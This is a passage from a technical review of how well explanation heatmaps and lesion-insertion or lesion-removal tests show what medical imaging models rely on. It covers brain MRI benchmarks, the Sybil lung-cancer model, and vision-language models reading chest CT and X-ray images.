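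These results are good evidence that two equally accurate networks can differ in how well their heatmaps mark the lesions. The reason is less certain. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that a network pre-trained on photographs keeps filters for objects such as cats and dogs, and that these filters interfere with explanation methods that pass signals back through the network. But the two kinds of pre-training also differed in the number of images and the type of task, and the brain scans came from the same collection as the test slices. Pre-training on scans from another hospital would show whether brain scans in general improve the heatmaps or only scans from this collection do.

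Matching the networks also creates a comparison that hospitals would rarely need to make. An engineer choosing by accuracy alone would pick a network pre-trained on photographs and then fully retrained. With full retraining, the advantage of pre-training on brain scans was much less general than when only one or two groups were retrained.

The most worrying result is how much top-n precision varied between slices. With the same method and accurate networks, it ranged from very good to very poor, even though every network had classified every scored slice correctly. Some of this variation may not reflect errors in the heatmaps, because a network may have used only some of a slice's lesions. Until someone repeats the test with a single lesion per slice, a good average score is weak evidence that an individual patient's heatmap is accurate.

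### Which methods marked the lesions best

Oliveira and colleagues show their scores as box plots and do not name a best method. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* gives numbers for similar methods on a smaller version of the same images. This second study used 7,500 slices of 128 by 128 pixels, divided equally between training, validation and testing. Its network was much smaller than VGG-16, with four convolutional layers, and classified more than 90% of the test slices correctly.

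The table gives the average share of a heatmap's importance that falls inside the lesions, and the earth mover's distance as a fraction of the longest distance in the image. A lower distance is better. The last two columns count only the parts of each heatmap that score above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1.

| Method | Share, whole heatmap | Distance, whole heatmap | Share, scores above 0.9 | Distance, scores above 0.9 |
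|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 10.6% | 0.101 | 46.2% | 0.166 |
| DeepLift | 10.3% | 0.103 | 43.1% | 0.171 |
| Gradient SHAP | 10.2% | 0.102 | 44.6% | 0.158 |
| Plain gradients | 6.7% | 0.124 | 19.6% | 0.171 |
| Guided backpropagation | 6.7% | 0.124 | 19.7% | 0.167 |
| Sobel filter | 5.0% | 0.137 | 0.0% | 0.276 |
| Laplace filter | 4.4% | 0.131 | 0.0% | 0.185 |
| PatternLocal | 3.1% | 0.166 | 17.3% | 0.102 |
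| LIME | 2.9% | 0.171 | 2.4% | 0.196 |

Integrated gradients, DeepLift and Gradient SHAP performed clearly best when measured over the whole heatmap. They assigned about twice as much importance to the lesions as the edge filters did, but nearly 90% of their importance was still outside the lesions.

Their lead over plain gradients may come partly from their formulas. All three methods compare the scan with a baseline, for which Oliveira and colleagues used a black image. As a result, the methods give almost no importance to the black area around the brain, which can fill up to 55% of a slice, whereas plain gradients can assign importance there. Restricting the scores to pixels inside the brain would remove this advantage. The black baseline also biases the scores toward bright pixels, as the reversed encoding in *Feature salience* showed.

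The edge filters did badly because the lesions have soft borders. When the researchers discarded all values below 0.9, almost none of the filters' output inside the lesions remained, since the sharpest edges in a brain slice belong to the anatomy. A method therefore cannot get a high score on this dataset just by marking the strongest edges. This is an advantage over test images with hard-edged shapes, where edge filters can do as well as explanation methods.

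### PatternLocal

The same paper introduced PatternLocal, a method intended to keep suppressors out of heatmaps. It applies the pattern method to the linear model that LIME fits near one scan, replacing each of LIME's weights with a covariance:

1. An algorithm divides the slice into superpixels, which are patches of neighboring pixels with similar brightness.
2. LIME fits its linear model and gives patch $j$ a weight $w_j$.
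3. PatternLocal applies the same patches to the training slices. For each training slice, it computes the linear model's output $\tilde y = \sum_j w_j z_j$, where $z_j$ is the slice's value in patch $j$.
4. It scores each patch by the covariance between $z_j$ and $\tilde y$, giving more weight to training slices that resemble the slice in question:

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_j, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

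The constant $\lambda$ keeps the result stable when there are few similar slices. Step 4 uses the linear model's output instead of the true label because the heatmap is supposed to explain the network, and the true label contains no information about the network.

The paper illustrates the idea with three features, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$. The label depends only on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign, so $x_3$ is a suppressor. A perfect model computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which equals $s_1 s_2$. If $s_1 = 3$, $s_2 = 1$ and $d = 1$, the gradient is 1 for $x_1$, 3 for $x_2$ and 2 for $x_3$, so the suppressor gets more importance than $x_1$.

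PatternLocal measures the covariance of $x_3$ with $x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3$. If $d$ rises by 1, $x_1$ rises by 1, $3x_2$ falls by 3 and $2x_3$ rises by 2. The sum doesn't change, so the covariance is zero and the suppressor gets no importance.

This derivation uses covariances from the whole dataset, although the method is meant to use a neighborhood. In a very narrow neighborhood with smoothly declining weights, the three features vary almost independently. The covariances are then nearly proportional to the original weights, and the suppressor is again rated as important. The neighborhood has to be wide enough to preserve the correlations and narrow enough for a linear approximation of the network to hold. In simulations of this example, PatternLocal reduced the suppressor's importance almost to zero.

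### Why patches scored badly on the brain slices

On the brain slices, PatternLocal and LIME had the two worst results over the whole heatmap, behind even the edge filters. The researchers suspect this is because many small scores add up. If a slice has 100 patches of equal size, three of which contain lesions, and those three score 1 while the other 97 score 0.1, the ranking is perfect, but 76% of the total importance lies in the wrong patches. A person looking at the heatmap would ignore the faint patches, but the share and the earth mover's distance include them all.

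The researchers therefore also scored only the parts above 0.9. PatternLocal then had the lowest earth mover's distance of all the methods, 0.102, which is about 18 pixels. It kept an average of 2.5 patches per slice, and LIME kept 4.5. The cutoff did not improve LIME's result, so faint patches cannot be the only reason it was bad, and LIME's strongest patches were mostly in the wrong place.

PatternLocal did less well on the share inside the lesions, at 17.3%. All five gradient-based methods had a higher share, and integrated gradients reached 46.2%. Patches limit this number, because a patch of 150 pixels that contains a lesion of 30 pixels can't have a share above 20%. PatternLocal may therefore have come close to the best result its patches allowed. Smaller patches would raise the limit, but LIME would have to estimate more weights, and PatternLocal had only 2,500 training slices to learn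 from.

For integrated gradients, the share of pixels above 0.9 that fell inside a lesion varied widely between slices, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points, compared with 6 for PatternLocal. A pixel-based heatmap may have only a handful of pixels above 0.9, and these often lie either all inside a lesion or all outside. The researchers estimate that the strongest marks of the gradient-based methods were in the right place only about half the time.

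The earth mover's distance also favors heatmaps that cover several lesions. If a few strong pixels all lie in one lesion, most of the importance has to be moved to the others, even though the network may have used only that one. PatternLocal's two or three large patches are more likely to be near several lesions, so it scores better partly because it marks more of them.

PatternLocal had another advantage in the comparison because it had four settings to tune, while plain gradients had none. The researchers tuned each adjustable method on the validation slices, with up to 200 trials, to minimize the earth mover's distance. This tuning needed lesion masks, which a hospital would not have for a new disease.

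On the brain slices, PatternLocal scored best on only one of the four measures in the table, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that it consistently outperformed existing methods on both benchmarks. The evidence is stronger on the XAI-TRIS images, where PatternLocal beat the other explanation methods on most of the nonlinear tasks and its lead over LIME grew as neighboring pixels became more alike.

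There are two possible reasons for the difference. The blend the researchers used erases most of the tissue under a lesion, which leaves few suppressors for PatternLocal to remove. The lesions also lie at random places, so a patch with a lesion in one slice usually contains healthy tissue in the others. The patch's covariance with the linear model's output then mostly reflects ordinary anatomy. The paper itself lists alignment between images as a condition for the method. A fairer test would put lesions at a few fixed places and multiply them with the tissue.

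### A detector that recognized the breast

Van Camp and colleagues swapped lesions and backgrounds to explain their mammogram detector and computed no heatmaps. The detector was a Mask R-CNN, a type of network that draws boxes around objects. It was pretrained on everyday photographs and then trained on the simulated clusters, and it turned out to have memorized its training images.

The table shows how many clusters the detector found after different numbers of passes through the training data. The first three rows have 16 images each, and the counts are calculated from the published percentages.

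| Images | 30 passes | 50 passes | 80 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| New clusters in the training breasts | 0 | 6 | 13 | 12 |
| Training clusters in new breasts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Validation images (of 48) | 0 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

The first two rows rise almost together, while the third stays at zero. Strict scoring is unlikely to explain the zeros, because a box counted as correct if it covered just over 10% of the true area. The new breasts also matched the old ones in side, viewing angle and thickness.

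The new clusters were in the same places as the old ones, so the experiment can't show how much the detector depended on a cluster being there. The simplest check would be to run the detector on the training breasts without any cluster. If it still drew the boxes, it would be relying entirely on what it had memorized. Van Camp and colleagues list other changes to test in future work, such as moving a cluster within the same breast or changing its brightness.

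This kind of memorization is unlikely to explain the brain results. In both brain studies, the background was unrelated to the label, so a network that had only memorized backgrounds would have performed at chance on new slices. The networks were mostly more than 90% accurate on slices they had not seen.

### A shared platform for comparisons

These studies used different networks, scores and image sizes, which makes it hard to compare explanation methods across them. *EXACT* describes a platform meant to solve this problem. A researcher downloads training images and a trained network, writes an explanation method to a fixed template and uploads the code. The platform runs the code on private test images and publishes the scores on a leaderboard. The scores are top-n precision, the earth mover's distance and the share of importance inside the correct region.

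The 2024 paper presents a prototype platform that its developers had tried only with the XAI-TRIS images. They planned to add the brain slices and a set of simple images with a strong distractor, and to host the platform at Germany's national metrology institute.

Giving everyone the same network removes differences in accuracy from the comparison, and keeping the test images private makes it harder to tune a method to the answers. But someone could still upload a program that finds the lesions itself without using the network. Its heatmaps would match the lesion masks almost perfectly but would not explain the network's predictions. The platform could catch this by also running each method on an untrained network, where a real explanation method's heatmaps should match the masks much less closely.

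*Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images*, from July 2026, used the brain slices to train two image generators that produce new lesions at chosen places. The generators learned what a lesion looks like from the artificial lesions, so their output imitates those rather than real disease. The researchers name real disease as the next step, and they have not yet tested an explanation method on the generated images.

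### Methods and networks without a test

None of these studies tested Grad-CAM, one of the best-known explanation methods, on inserted lesions. The nearest substitute is Rattenberry's 2022 thesis, *Evaluation of Feature Attribution Methods in Interpretable Machine Learning*, which used a watermark instead of a lesion. Rattenberry added the watermark to some chest X-rays from a COVID-19 database and changed the labels so that only these images counted as positive. An accurate network therefore had to rely on the watermark.

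The thesis compared Grad-CAM with four related methods on two networks, ResNet-34 and VGG-16. It scored heatmaps by intersection over union, the area shared by the marked region and the watermark divided by the total area they cover. FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers instead of one, appeared to be the most precise. Some heatmaps missed the watermark altogether. Because a watermark is conspicuous, these results can't show how Grad-CAM would perform on a faint lesion.

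SmoothGrad is another important omission, because Siegel and colleagues found it the best method for locating real white matter lesions, the kind Oliveira and colleagues tried to imitate. Running it on the artificial lesions would be easy and would show whether tests on real and artificial lesions agree. Occlusion is also missing.

All the classifiers in the heatmap tests were convolutional networks. These studies did not run a comparable test on vision transformers, which split an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. Gallée and colleagues examined the attention heatmaps of one transformer, but only by eye and on drawn nodules. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) applies Grad-CAM and two related methods to six models, including a transformer, but scores the heatmaps against masks of real tumors.

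The results for older networks may not carry over to transformers. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, for example, depend on how a network handles negative values, and many transformers handle them differently from VGG. The brain slices and the method for making the lesions already exist, so testing this would mainly require training a transformer on slices with inserted lesions. Three-dimensional scans would take more work, because the lesions would need a consistent shape across neighboring slices.

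## Results for finished models tested with inserted or removed lesions

Unlike the networks in the brain-slice studies, which were trained on inserted lesions, the models hospitals use learned from real patients and may respond weakly or not at all to an inserted lesion. Before judging such a model's heatmaps, evaluators therefore need to check whether inserting or removing a lesion changes its output. If the output stays the same, a heatmap that marks the lesion misrepresents the model.

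Inserting a lesion into a healthy scan tests whether the lesion alone is enough to change the model's output, while removing a real one tests whether the output depended on it, given everything else in the scan. Most researchers who have run these tests on finished models did not compute heatmaps, so their results are mainly about how the models behave rather than how well explanation methods find lesions.

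### Sybil with nodules removed and added

Sybil uses one low-dose chest CT to estimate a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years. It was trained on more than 28,000 scans from the National Lung Screening Trial and has performed well in many validation studies. In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) edited the nodules in CT scans and recorded how Sybil's risk score changed.

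They edited the scans with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic image step by step. They trained it to fill in missing parts of small cubes from screening scans. To remove a nodule, they blanked it out and had the model fill the gap. Nodules rarely take up more than 0.1% of the lung, so the model almost always fills the gap with healthy tissue. To add a nodule, they pasted in a real one from another patient, added some noise and had the model remove the noise, which blends the nodule into its new surroundings.

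The attribution for a nodule $r$ added to scan $x$ at position $c$ is the change in Sybil's score:

$$\psi_c = f(x_{c \leftarrow r}) - f(x)$$

Here $f$ is the predicted risk on the log-odds scale, so an increase of 0.69 means that the nodule doubled the predicted odds of cancer. Repeating the insertion at many positions maps where Sybil would respond to the nodule. A heatmap, by contrast, is meant to show what Sybil used in the original scan.

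For removal, the researchers ran Sybil on every combination of present and absent nodules and fitted

$$f \approx \mu + \sum_i \phi_i n_i + \sum_{i<j} \phi_{ij} n_i n_j$$

where $n_i$ is 1 if nodule $i$ is present and 0 if not, and $\mu$ is the score without any nodules. A scan with five nodules has 32 versions. The fit was nearly perfect for most scans even without the last term, which the researchers consider strong evidence that Sybil adds up the effects of separate nodules.

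Part of this result follows from arithmetic. A scan with one nodule has only two versions, and two coefficients always fit two numbers exactly. With the last term included, the same is true of scans with two nodules. LUNA25, the larger of the two test datasets, has an average of 1.5 annotated nodules per scan, so many of its scans could not have provided evidence against the claim. The measured effect of removing a nodule is still valid.

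To check the edits, two radiologists looked at 40 cubes, half with real healthy tissue and half with a nodule removed. They told them apart 57% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. They also compared 110 pairs of original and inserted nodules, spread over 11 noise levels. Too little noise left visible artifacts and too much changed the nodule, so the researchers chose a level of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. These tests are small, with about ten pairs per noise level, and a network may detect traces of editing that a radiologist misses.

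Removing the nodules shows how much of the predicted risk came from them. If the risk is 10% with them and 4% without them, they contributed 60% of it. In one false alarm where the nodules contributed 60%, almost all of that came from a large, dense nodule that a radiologist would also have found suspicious. But in many of the confirmed cancers in LUNA25, the nodules contributed almost nothing. In one cancer case that Sybil correctly rated as high-risk, the nodules counted as evidence against cancer, but their interaction canceled this out.

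The nodules' low contributions in LUNA25 may be partly due to the removal method. The researchers had only the nodules' coordinates, so they removed spheres, which could have left parts of large or irregular nodules behind. Nodules contributed more in the second dataset, for which radiologists had drawn precise outlines. Sobieski and colleagues attribute the difference to the second dataset's more severe cases, but the better outlines may also explain part of it.

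### Nodule position, electrodes and metal snaps

The researchers inserted the same malignant nodule at more than 5,000 positions in one patient's scan. Sybil responded strongly to it at the base of the lung, more weakly near the pleura (the membrane around the lung) and not at all at another site. The researchers then inserted each of 20 nodules at about 900 positions in each of 12 scans, roughly 200,000 insertions in total.

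Nodules in the upper lobes raised the score more, which agrees with established clinical risk models. Malignant nodules raised it less when they were close to the pleura. This weakness is worrying because adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer, mostly grows in the outer lung. The researchers suspect the weakness comes from the zeros a convolutional network adds around the border of its input. This explanation is uncertain because the chest wall lies between the pleura and the border of the image.

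Distance from the pleura explained only 7% of the variation in the attributions. Letting the effect differ between nodules raised this to 46%, but some of the increase may reflect that certain nodules raise the score more wherever they are. Still, an experimenter who inserts a nodule near the pleura and gets a blank heatmap should check Sybil's score at that position before concluding that the explanation method failed.

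The researchers also looked for features other than nodules that influenced Sybil's score. Sybil's attention mechanism gives some parts of a scan more weight, and its training encouraged these weights to match radiologists' outlines. The researchers selected the regions with the highest weights, had the generator replace them, and measured the change in the score. In one patient without cancer, half of the predicted risk came from two ECG electrodes on the chest. Sybil may have learned that patients with electrodes tend to be sicker. Other influential regions contained part of the jaw, an enlarged thyroid and what looked like the metal snaps of a hospital gown.

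Replacing random regions of the lung had almost no effect on Sybil's predictions, so Sybil does not react to every edit. This control is not fully adequate for the electrode edits, because electrodes lie outside the lungs, where the generator may leave different traces. Replacing a patch of bare skin next to an electrode would be a better control. The paper also presents the artifacts as individual cases and does not count how often they affect Sybil's predictions.

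The audit examined only one kind of heatmap, attention weights. The researchers used them to find regions that affected the score, but the weights alone do not show which regions raised the risk and which lowered it. Sobieski and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or other standard methods on the same scans, although the electrodes would make a good test case.

In a side experiment, the researchers filled the nodules with flat values, like occlusion's gray square, instead of generated tissue. The attributions varied widely with the value they chose. Attributions with generated tissue hardly varied, but the comparison favors the generator because its spread came from five repeats of one procedure, while the spread for flat values came from four different fills.

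### Seven models and 55 chest CTs

Koser and colleagues ran a similar test on seven vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They asked each model whether a CT showed a lung nodule and calculated a score from the probabilities of the two answers:

$$s = \log\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})}$$

Each patient's scan was scored with and without an inserted nodule, a sphere of 3 to 30 mm. The paired response $P$ is the share of comparisons in which the nodule raised the score, with ties counted as half. A model that doesn't respond to the nodule has a $P$ of about 0.5. With 55 patients, $P$ had to exceed about 0.63 to count as a consistent response. The response counted as specific to the nodule only if the score was also consistently higher with the nodule than after a sham edit, which added only the noise.

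$P$ shows how reliably the score rises and says little about how far. The AUC, here calculated over patients instead of pixels, compares a random patient with a nodule to a random patient without one. Suppose the nodule raises the score by $\mu$ on average, and the patients' scores without nodules have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The difference between two random patients then has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, so if scores are normally distributed and the nodule has about the same effect in everyone,

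$$\text{AUC} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a nodule raises every patient's score by 1 and $\sigma$ is 5, $P$ is a perfect 1 but the AUC is only 0.56. MedGemma 1.5, a medical model from Google, came close to this situation. Its score rose for 94% of the 20 mm nodules, by an average of $0.81\sigma$. The formula gives an AUC of 0.72, which is also what the researchers measured.

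For heatmaps, $P$ is the more useful number, because a heatmap explains the output for a single scan. A model can be poor at separating patients and still respond to nearly every nodule. Its heatmaps should then mark both the nodules and whatever else makes the scores differ so much between patients.

The table shows the smallest solid nodule that produced a specific response, the number of transplanted real nodules that produced one, and the AUC on real scans before and after the researchers removed the nodules. CT-RATE and LIDC-IDRI are public collections of chest CTs.

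| Model | Smallest nodule | Transplanted nodules | CT-RATE, before → after | LIDC-IDRI, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3D-LaMed (Phi-3) | none | 1 of 30 | 0.57 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.43 |
| M3D-LaMed (Llama 2) | none | 0 of 30 | 0.48 → 0.49 | 0.56 → 0.57 |
| Med3DVLM | none | 0 of 30 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 0.57 → 0.56 |
| CT-CHAT | none | 0 of 30 | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.65 → 0.65 |
| NV-Reason-CT | 5 mm | 27 of 30 | 0.93 → 0.82 | 0.88 → 0.60 |
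| MedGemma 1.5 | 12 mm | 17 of 30 | 0.76 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.60 |
| Qwen3-VL | 12 mm | 14 of 30 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 0.59 → 0.51 |

Four of the seven models did not respond consistently to inserted spherical nodules of any size, even 30 mm. A simple statistical detector could still find nodules of 8 mm or more in the images these models received, so preprocessing had not erased them. Inserting fluid around the lungs raised the scores of all seven models, so the four models' scores did depend on the scans. For CT-CHAT, 50 ml of fluid was enough to raise the score.

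The sham edits mattered most for air around the lung. Noise without any air raised MedGemma's score in up to 73% of comparisons, and the inserted air did no better than this noise. Without the sham edit as a comparison, MedGemma would have seemed to detect the air. The sham edits for nodules had no consistent effect on any model.

Koser and colleagues also asked the models which side the nodule was on. MedGemma seemed to say "right" for 92% of the scans when judged by the first word of its answer. When the researchers supplied the words "The nodule is in the" and read the next word, it named the correct side for 83% of the nodules of 20 mm or more. Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, named the wrong side for 89% of these nodules. It had evidently located them but mixed up left and right, perhaps because radiologists display a patient's right side on the left of the image. A wrong answer about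 location therefore doesn't prove that a model missed the lesion, and a heatmap that marked the nodule could have been accurate.

The spheres' artificial appearance is unlikely to explain why some models did not respond. Giving the spheres softer edges, closer to those of real nodules, changed $P$ by at most 0.13 and the AUC by at most 0.06. Only the same three models responded to transplanted real nodules, and they responded less strongly than to spheres of similar size, so a test with spheres may overestimate how well a model responds to real disease.

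### CT-CHAT without the nodules

CT-CHAT had an AUC of 0.72 for real nodules in CT-RATE, the collection it was trained on. Koser and colleagues took 68 of the scans with nodules and replaced every nodule they had a mask for with healthy lung from the same scan. The AUC for these scans was 0.71 before and after, and the typical change in CT-CHAT's score was zero. This suggests that the AUC for real nodules overstates how well CT-CHAT detects them.

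CT-CHAT must therefore be using something else that differs between patients with and without nodules, such as other signs of disease. The study did not test what it is. The masks may have missed some nodules, but that wouldn't explain why removing the others had no effect. Unfamiliar scans can't explain it either, because the nodules were removed from the kind of scan closest to CT-CHAT's training data. A heatmap that marks the nodule as the reason for CT-CHAT's answer is almost certainly wrong, even if it matches a radiologist's outline perfectly.

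Removing nodules from LIDC-IDRI scans lowered NV-Reason-CT's AUC from 0.88 to 0.60, as expected of a model that relies on nodules. On CT-RATE, the AUC fell only from 0.93 to 0.82. Either the model also uses other signs there, or the removal was less complete, because software drew the CT-RATE masks, whereas radiologists drew those for LIDC-IDRI. If the model does use other signs, an accurate heatmap would also mark areas outside the nodule.

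Across the seven models and two findings, nodules and fluid, the AUCs for synthetic and real findings had a rank correlation of 0.79. Much of this correlation comes from the difference between the two findings. Within each finding it was 0.57, which is weak evidence with only seven models. A perfect correlation would be undesirable, because real scans contain other clues that the test with inserted nodules is meant to exclude. CT-CHAT, for example, has a higher AUC for real nodules than for synthetic ones because of these clues.

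### Scans rendered from masks

In *iTrialSpace*, Tushar, Momy and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of synthetic scans. They placed masks of real nodules in maps of other patients' anatomy, and a generator rendered the whole CT from each combined map. This makes it easy to control the size, lobe and number of nodules. But the whole image changes along with the nodule, so a difference in a model's output is harder to attribute to the nodule than after a local edit.

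The system has 13 modes, each varying one property of the patient group. The researchers tested three vision-language models on 42,382 synthetic and 13,087 real nodules, asking whether a nodule was present, which lobe it was in and how large it was. They repeated the questions with a box or contour drawn around the nodule.

Without a marker, MedGemma reported a nodule in 22% of the real cases and 18% of the synthetic ones. With a marker, these rates rose to as much as 95% and 89%. Since every case contained a nodule, a model could get a perfect score by answering "yes" whenever it saw a marker. Another model, LLaVA-Med, almost always answered "yes" even without a marker.

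Controlling the makeup of the patient group can reveal a shortcut, as the question about nodule size shows. With a realistic mix of sizes, MedGemma chose the correct one of four size classes 51.5% of the time. When the researchers made all sizes equally common, its accuracy fell to 20.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The model had apparently been favoring common answers instead of basing them on the nodule's size.

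Two analyses of the same synthetic data give conflicting results on whether accuracy on size depends more on the scan or the nodule, so this finding needs more caution. Tushar and colleagues put nodules from each dataset into scans from the others and found that the scan mattered more. For the model BiomedCLIP, accuracy varied by 29.3 percentage points between sources of scans and by 3.3 points between sources of nodules. Tushar and Rubin (2026), in *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs*, analyzed the data with five models and found the opposite, with accuracy varying by 24 points between sources of nodules and by only 2 points between sources of scans.

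The different models may account for some of this, but the two sources may also have been mixed up in the first analysis. MedGemma's reported accuracy was 0% for all nodules placed in scans from a collection of advanced lung cancers, which is hard to explain if the nodules varied in size. It would make sense if the nodules themselves came from that collection, where the median diameter is 52 mm, and MedGemma never chose the largest class. Until someone resolves the conflict, the claim that anatomy matters more than the nodule is unreliable.

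Tushar and Rubin mainly asked whether a hospital could use synthetic scans to choose a model. They compared how five models ranked on 85,021 synthetic and 26,085 real CT slices. The average rank correlation was 0.98 for nodule presence and size and 0.80 for lobe. The best model on synthetic slices was also the best on real ones in all four settings for presence and all four for size, but in none of the four for lobe.

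The synthetic nodules came from the same seven datasets as the real ones, so the researchers removed nodules from the synthetic set one dataset at a time. The best synthetic model was still the best on the removed dataset's real slices in 26 of 28 comparisons for presence, 19 of 28 for size and none of 28 for lobe.

The figure of 0.98 for presence is less impressive than it sounds, because the ranking partly reflects how well the models respond to markers. In three of the four settings, only the slices with nodules had a marker. On real slices without markers, the best model had a balanced accuracy of only 0.65 (guessing gives 0.5). In about half of the cases, four of the models all missed the same nodule, and the fifth, LLaVA-Med, answered "yes" to almost everything. For size, only two models did much better than a trivial predictor. The study gives decent evidence that synthetic scans can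 identify the best of several weak models. It did not rank explanation methods, which could behave differently.

### Lesions removed from mammograms and X-rays

Removal tests on two-dimensional images have produced results similar to CT-CHAT's. In *Accuracy overstates evidence grounding and abstention reliability in mammography vision-language models*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed annotated lesions from mammograms and made lesion-free edits as a control. According to Koser and colleagues, the test showed that the models used the lesions less than their accuracy suggested.

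*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested models by covering either the relevant region of a chest X-ray or an irrelevant one. Some models' answers didn't depend on the image, and other models used it only for certain findings. A model given only the text of the question was about as accurate as models also given the X-ray, because the name of a finding is a good clue to whether it is present. A heatmap of the X-ray can't explain an answer that came from the wording of the question.

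### Heatmaps for answers that depend on the finding

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, combined the two tests, first checking that a model used a finding and then scoring the heatmaps. They took 6,170 questions about findings that experts had marked with boxes on chest X-rays and put them to six vision-language models. They kept a case only if it passed three checks:

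1. The model answered correctly.
2. Its answer changed when an image generator removed the finding from the box.
3. Its answer stayed the same when the generator edited the rest of the X-ray instead.

When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, 5% of the cases passed the checks. Depending on the model and dataset, 4% to 34% of the correct answers passed. Every question was about a finding that was present, so a model could be right just by tending to say "yes". But a correct answer that failed the checks wasn't necessarily a guess, because the generator may have left traces of the finding or the model may have had other evidence. The probability behind an answer can also fall without changing the answer, and the score used by Koser and colleagues would have detected that fall.

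The researchers tested 11 existing explanation methods on the 1,880 remaining cases. They drew boxes around the highest-scoring parts of each heatmap and compared them with the experts' boxes. In the table, the first number is the intersection over union and the second is precision, both as percentages.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39 / 39 | 8 / 8 | 23 / 23 |
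| Grad-CAM | 34 / 45 | 9 / 12 | 20 / 26 |
| Occlusion | 22 / 60 | 14 / 22 | 21 / 44 |
| Integrated gradients | 12 / 46 | 9 / 15 | 13 / 34 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 6 / 23 | 2 / 3 | 4 / 12 |
| MedFocus | 54 / 65 | 15 / 16 | 33 / 41 |

Gradient-weighted attention covered nearly all of the experts' regions, but its precision was so low that it must have marked almost the entire X-ray, which makes it a useful null baseline. Grad-CAM had a lower intersection over union than this baseline on two of the three datasets, and its precision was only slightly higher. Xiong and colleagues also tuned the cutoffs for occlusion, integrated gradients and a method based on a single attention head. These methods' average intersection over union rose to between 25% and 26%, about the same as the baseline's 26%.

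Occlusion looks much better on precision. Its marks were 1.5 to 3 times as likely to lie in the right region as the baseline's. It marked part of the evidence and missed the rest, which intersection over union penalizes heavily when the experts' boxes are large. A model may also need only part of a box, so some of the missed area may not be an error.

MedFocus, the researchers' own method, blacks out anatomical regions such as the heart or the left lung and marks the one whose loss most reduces the probability of the model's answer. It had the highest intersection over union on all three datasets, but plain occlusion was more precise on two. MedFocus had its largest lead on ImaGenome, where it may have had an advantage because it took its list of regions from that dataset.

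The selection of cases probably favors MedFocus and occlusion, because it keeps only cases in which changing a region changes the model's answer, and both methods look for such regions. The poor results for Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation are still hard to excuse, because the model's answer changed in every scored case when the finding disappeared.

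## Whether inserted lesions are realistic enough

Inserted lesions can look different from real ones, appear where the disease rarely occurs, or lack the other changes that come with it. The diagnostic task can also be one that no doctor faces. These problems are largely separate. For example, a lesion cut from a patient's scan looks right but may be inserted in the wrong place, and a crude white spot may still be in a plausible place and used in a sensible task. These problems matter for a heatmap test only if they change how the model or the explanation method handles the lesion.

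### Inserted and real white matter hyperintensities

The brain slices of Oliveira and colleagues are a good case to check because their lesions imitate white matter hyperintensities, which radiologists have described in detail. Real hyperintensities are bright on two types of MRI image, T2-weighted and FLAIR, but not on T1-weighted images, which is the type these slices are. *Ontario Neurodegenerative Disease Research Initiative (ONDRI)*, a description of one research program's MRI methods, notes that they often look the same as gray matter on T1-weighted images. Healthy white matter is brighter than gray matter on these images, so such a lesion appears as a dark patch. The diagnostic criteria in *Linear brain measurement*, a study of elderly patients, also describe the lesions as equally bright or darker on T1.

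Most of the lesions that Oliveira and colleagues inserted probably had the wrong contrast. Lesions should look dark in these scans, but the team meant theirs to be white, and researchers who later worked with the same images describe a lesion as a brighter region. If the team blended the lesions into the scan at a value of 0.5, those in tissue with a brightness of 0.6 or 0.7 would have come out dark, and so roughly right by accident. The wrong contrast could affect the ranking of explanation methods, since some methods favor bright pixels, as the watermark study showed. Using FLAIR scans as backgrounds or making the lesions darker would fix the problem.

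The inserted lesions are also in the wrong places. They lie at random locations in the brain, including the cortex, which is not among the usual sites listed in *Analysis of Risk Factors for White Matter Hyperintensity in Older Adults*. Real hyperintensities near the ventricles lie symmetrically on both sides, while those deeper in the white matter are smaller and less symmetrical, according to *Pathophysiology and probable etiology of cerebral small vessel disease*. *Aging-related lateral ventricular shape changes and corresponding mechanical loading* found the ones near the ventricles mainly along the ventricles' edges and at their front and rear horns.

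Random placement makes the test easier in one respect, because it puts fewer lesions against the ventricles. The border of a ventricle is a high-contrast edge, and some explanation methods mark it whatever the task. When a lesion touches that border, it is hard to tell whether a method has marked the lesion or the border. Realistic placement has a drawback too, because if every lesion lay beside a ventricle, a map that always marked the ventricles would score well without explaining anything. An experimenter who copies the real distribution of lesion locations should therefore use the average lesion mask of the training images as an extra null baseline.

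Real hyperintensities also come with other changes. *Advanced neuroimaging of vascular cognitive impairment and dementia* lists other signs of small vessel disease on MRI, including small cavities, tiny bleeds, widened spaces around blood vessels and brain shrinkage. *A framework of biomarkers for brain aging* states that hyperintensities appear gradually after age 50 and links them to age-related shrinkage. The background scans come from healthy people aged 22 to 37, who have few of these changes. Hyperintensities can still occur at that age. In *White Matter Hyperintensities in Young Patients from a Neurological Outpatient Clinic*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found mostly mild hyperintensities in 37% of 887 patients aged 16 to 45, though these patients had a medical reason for the scan.

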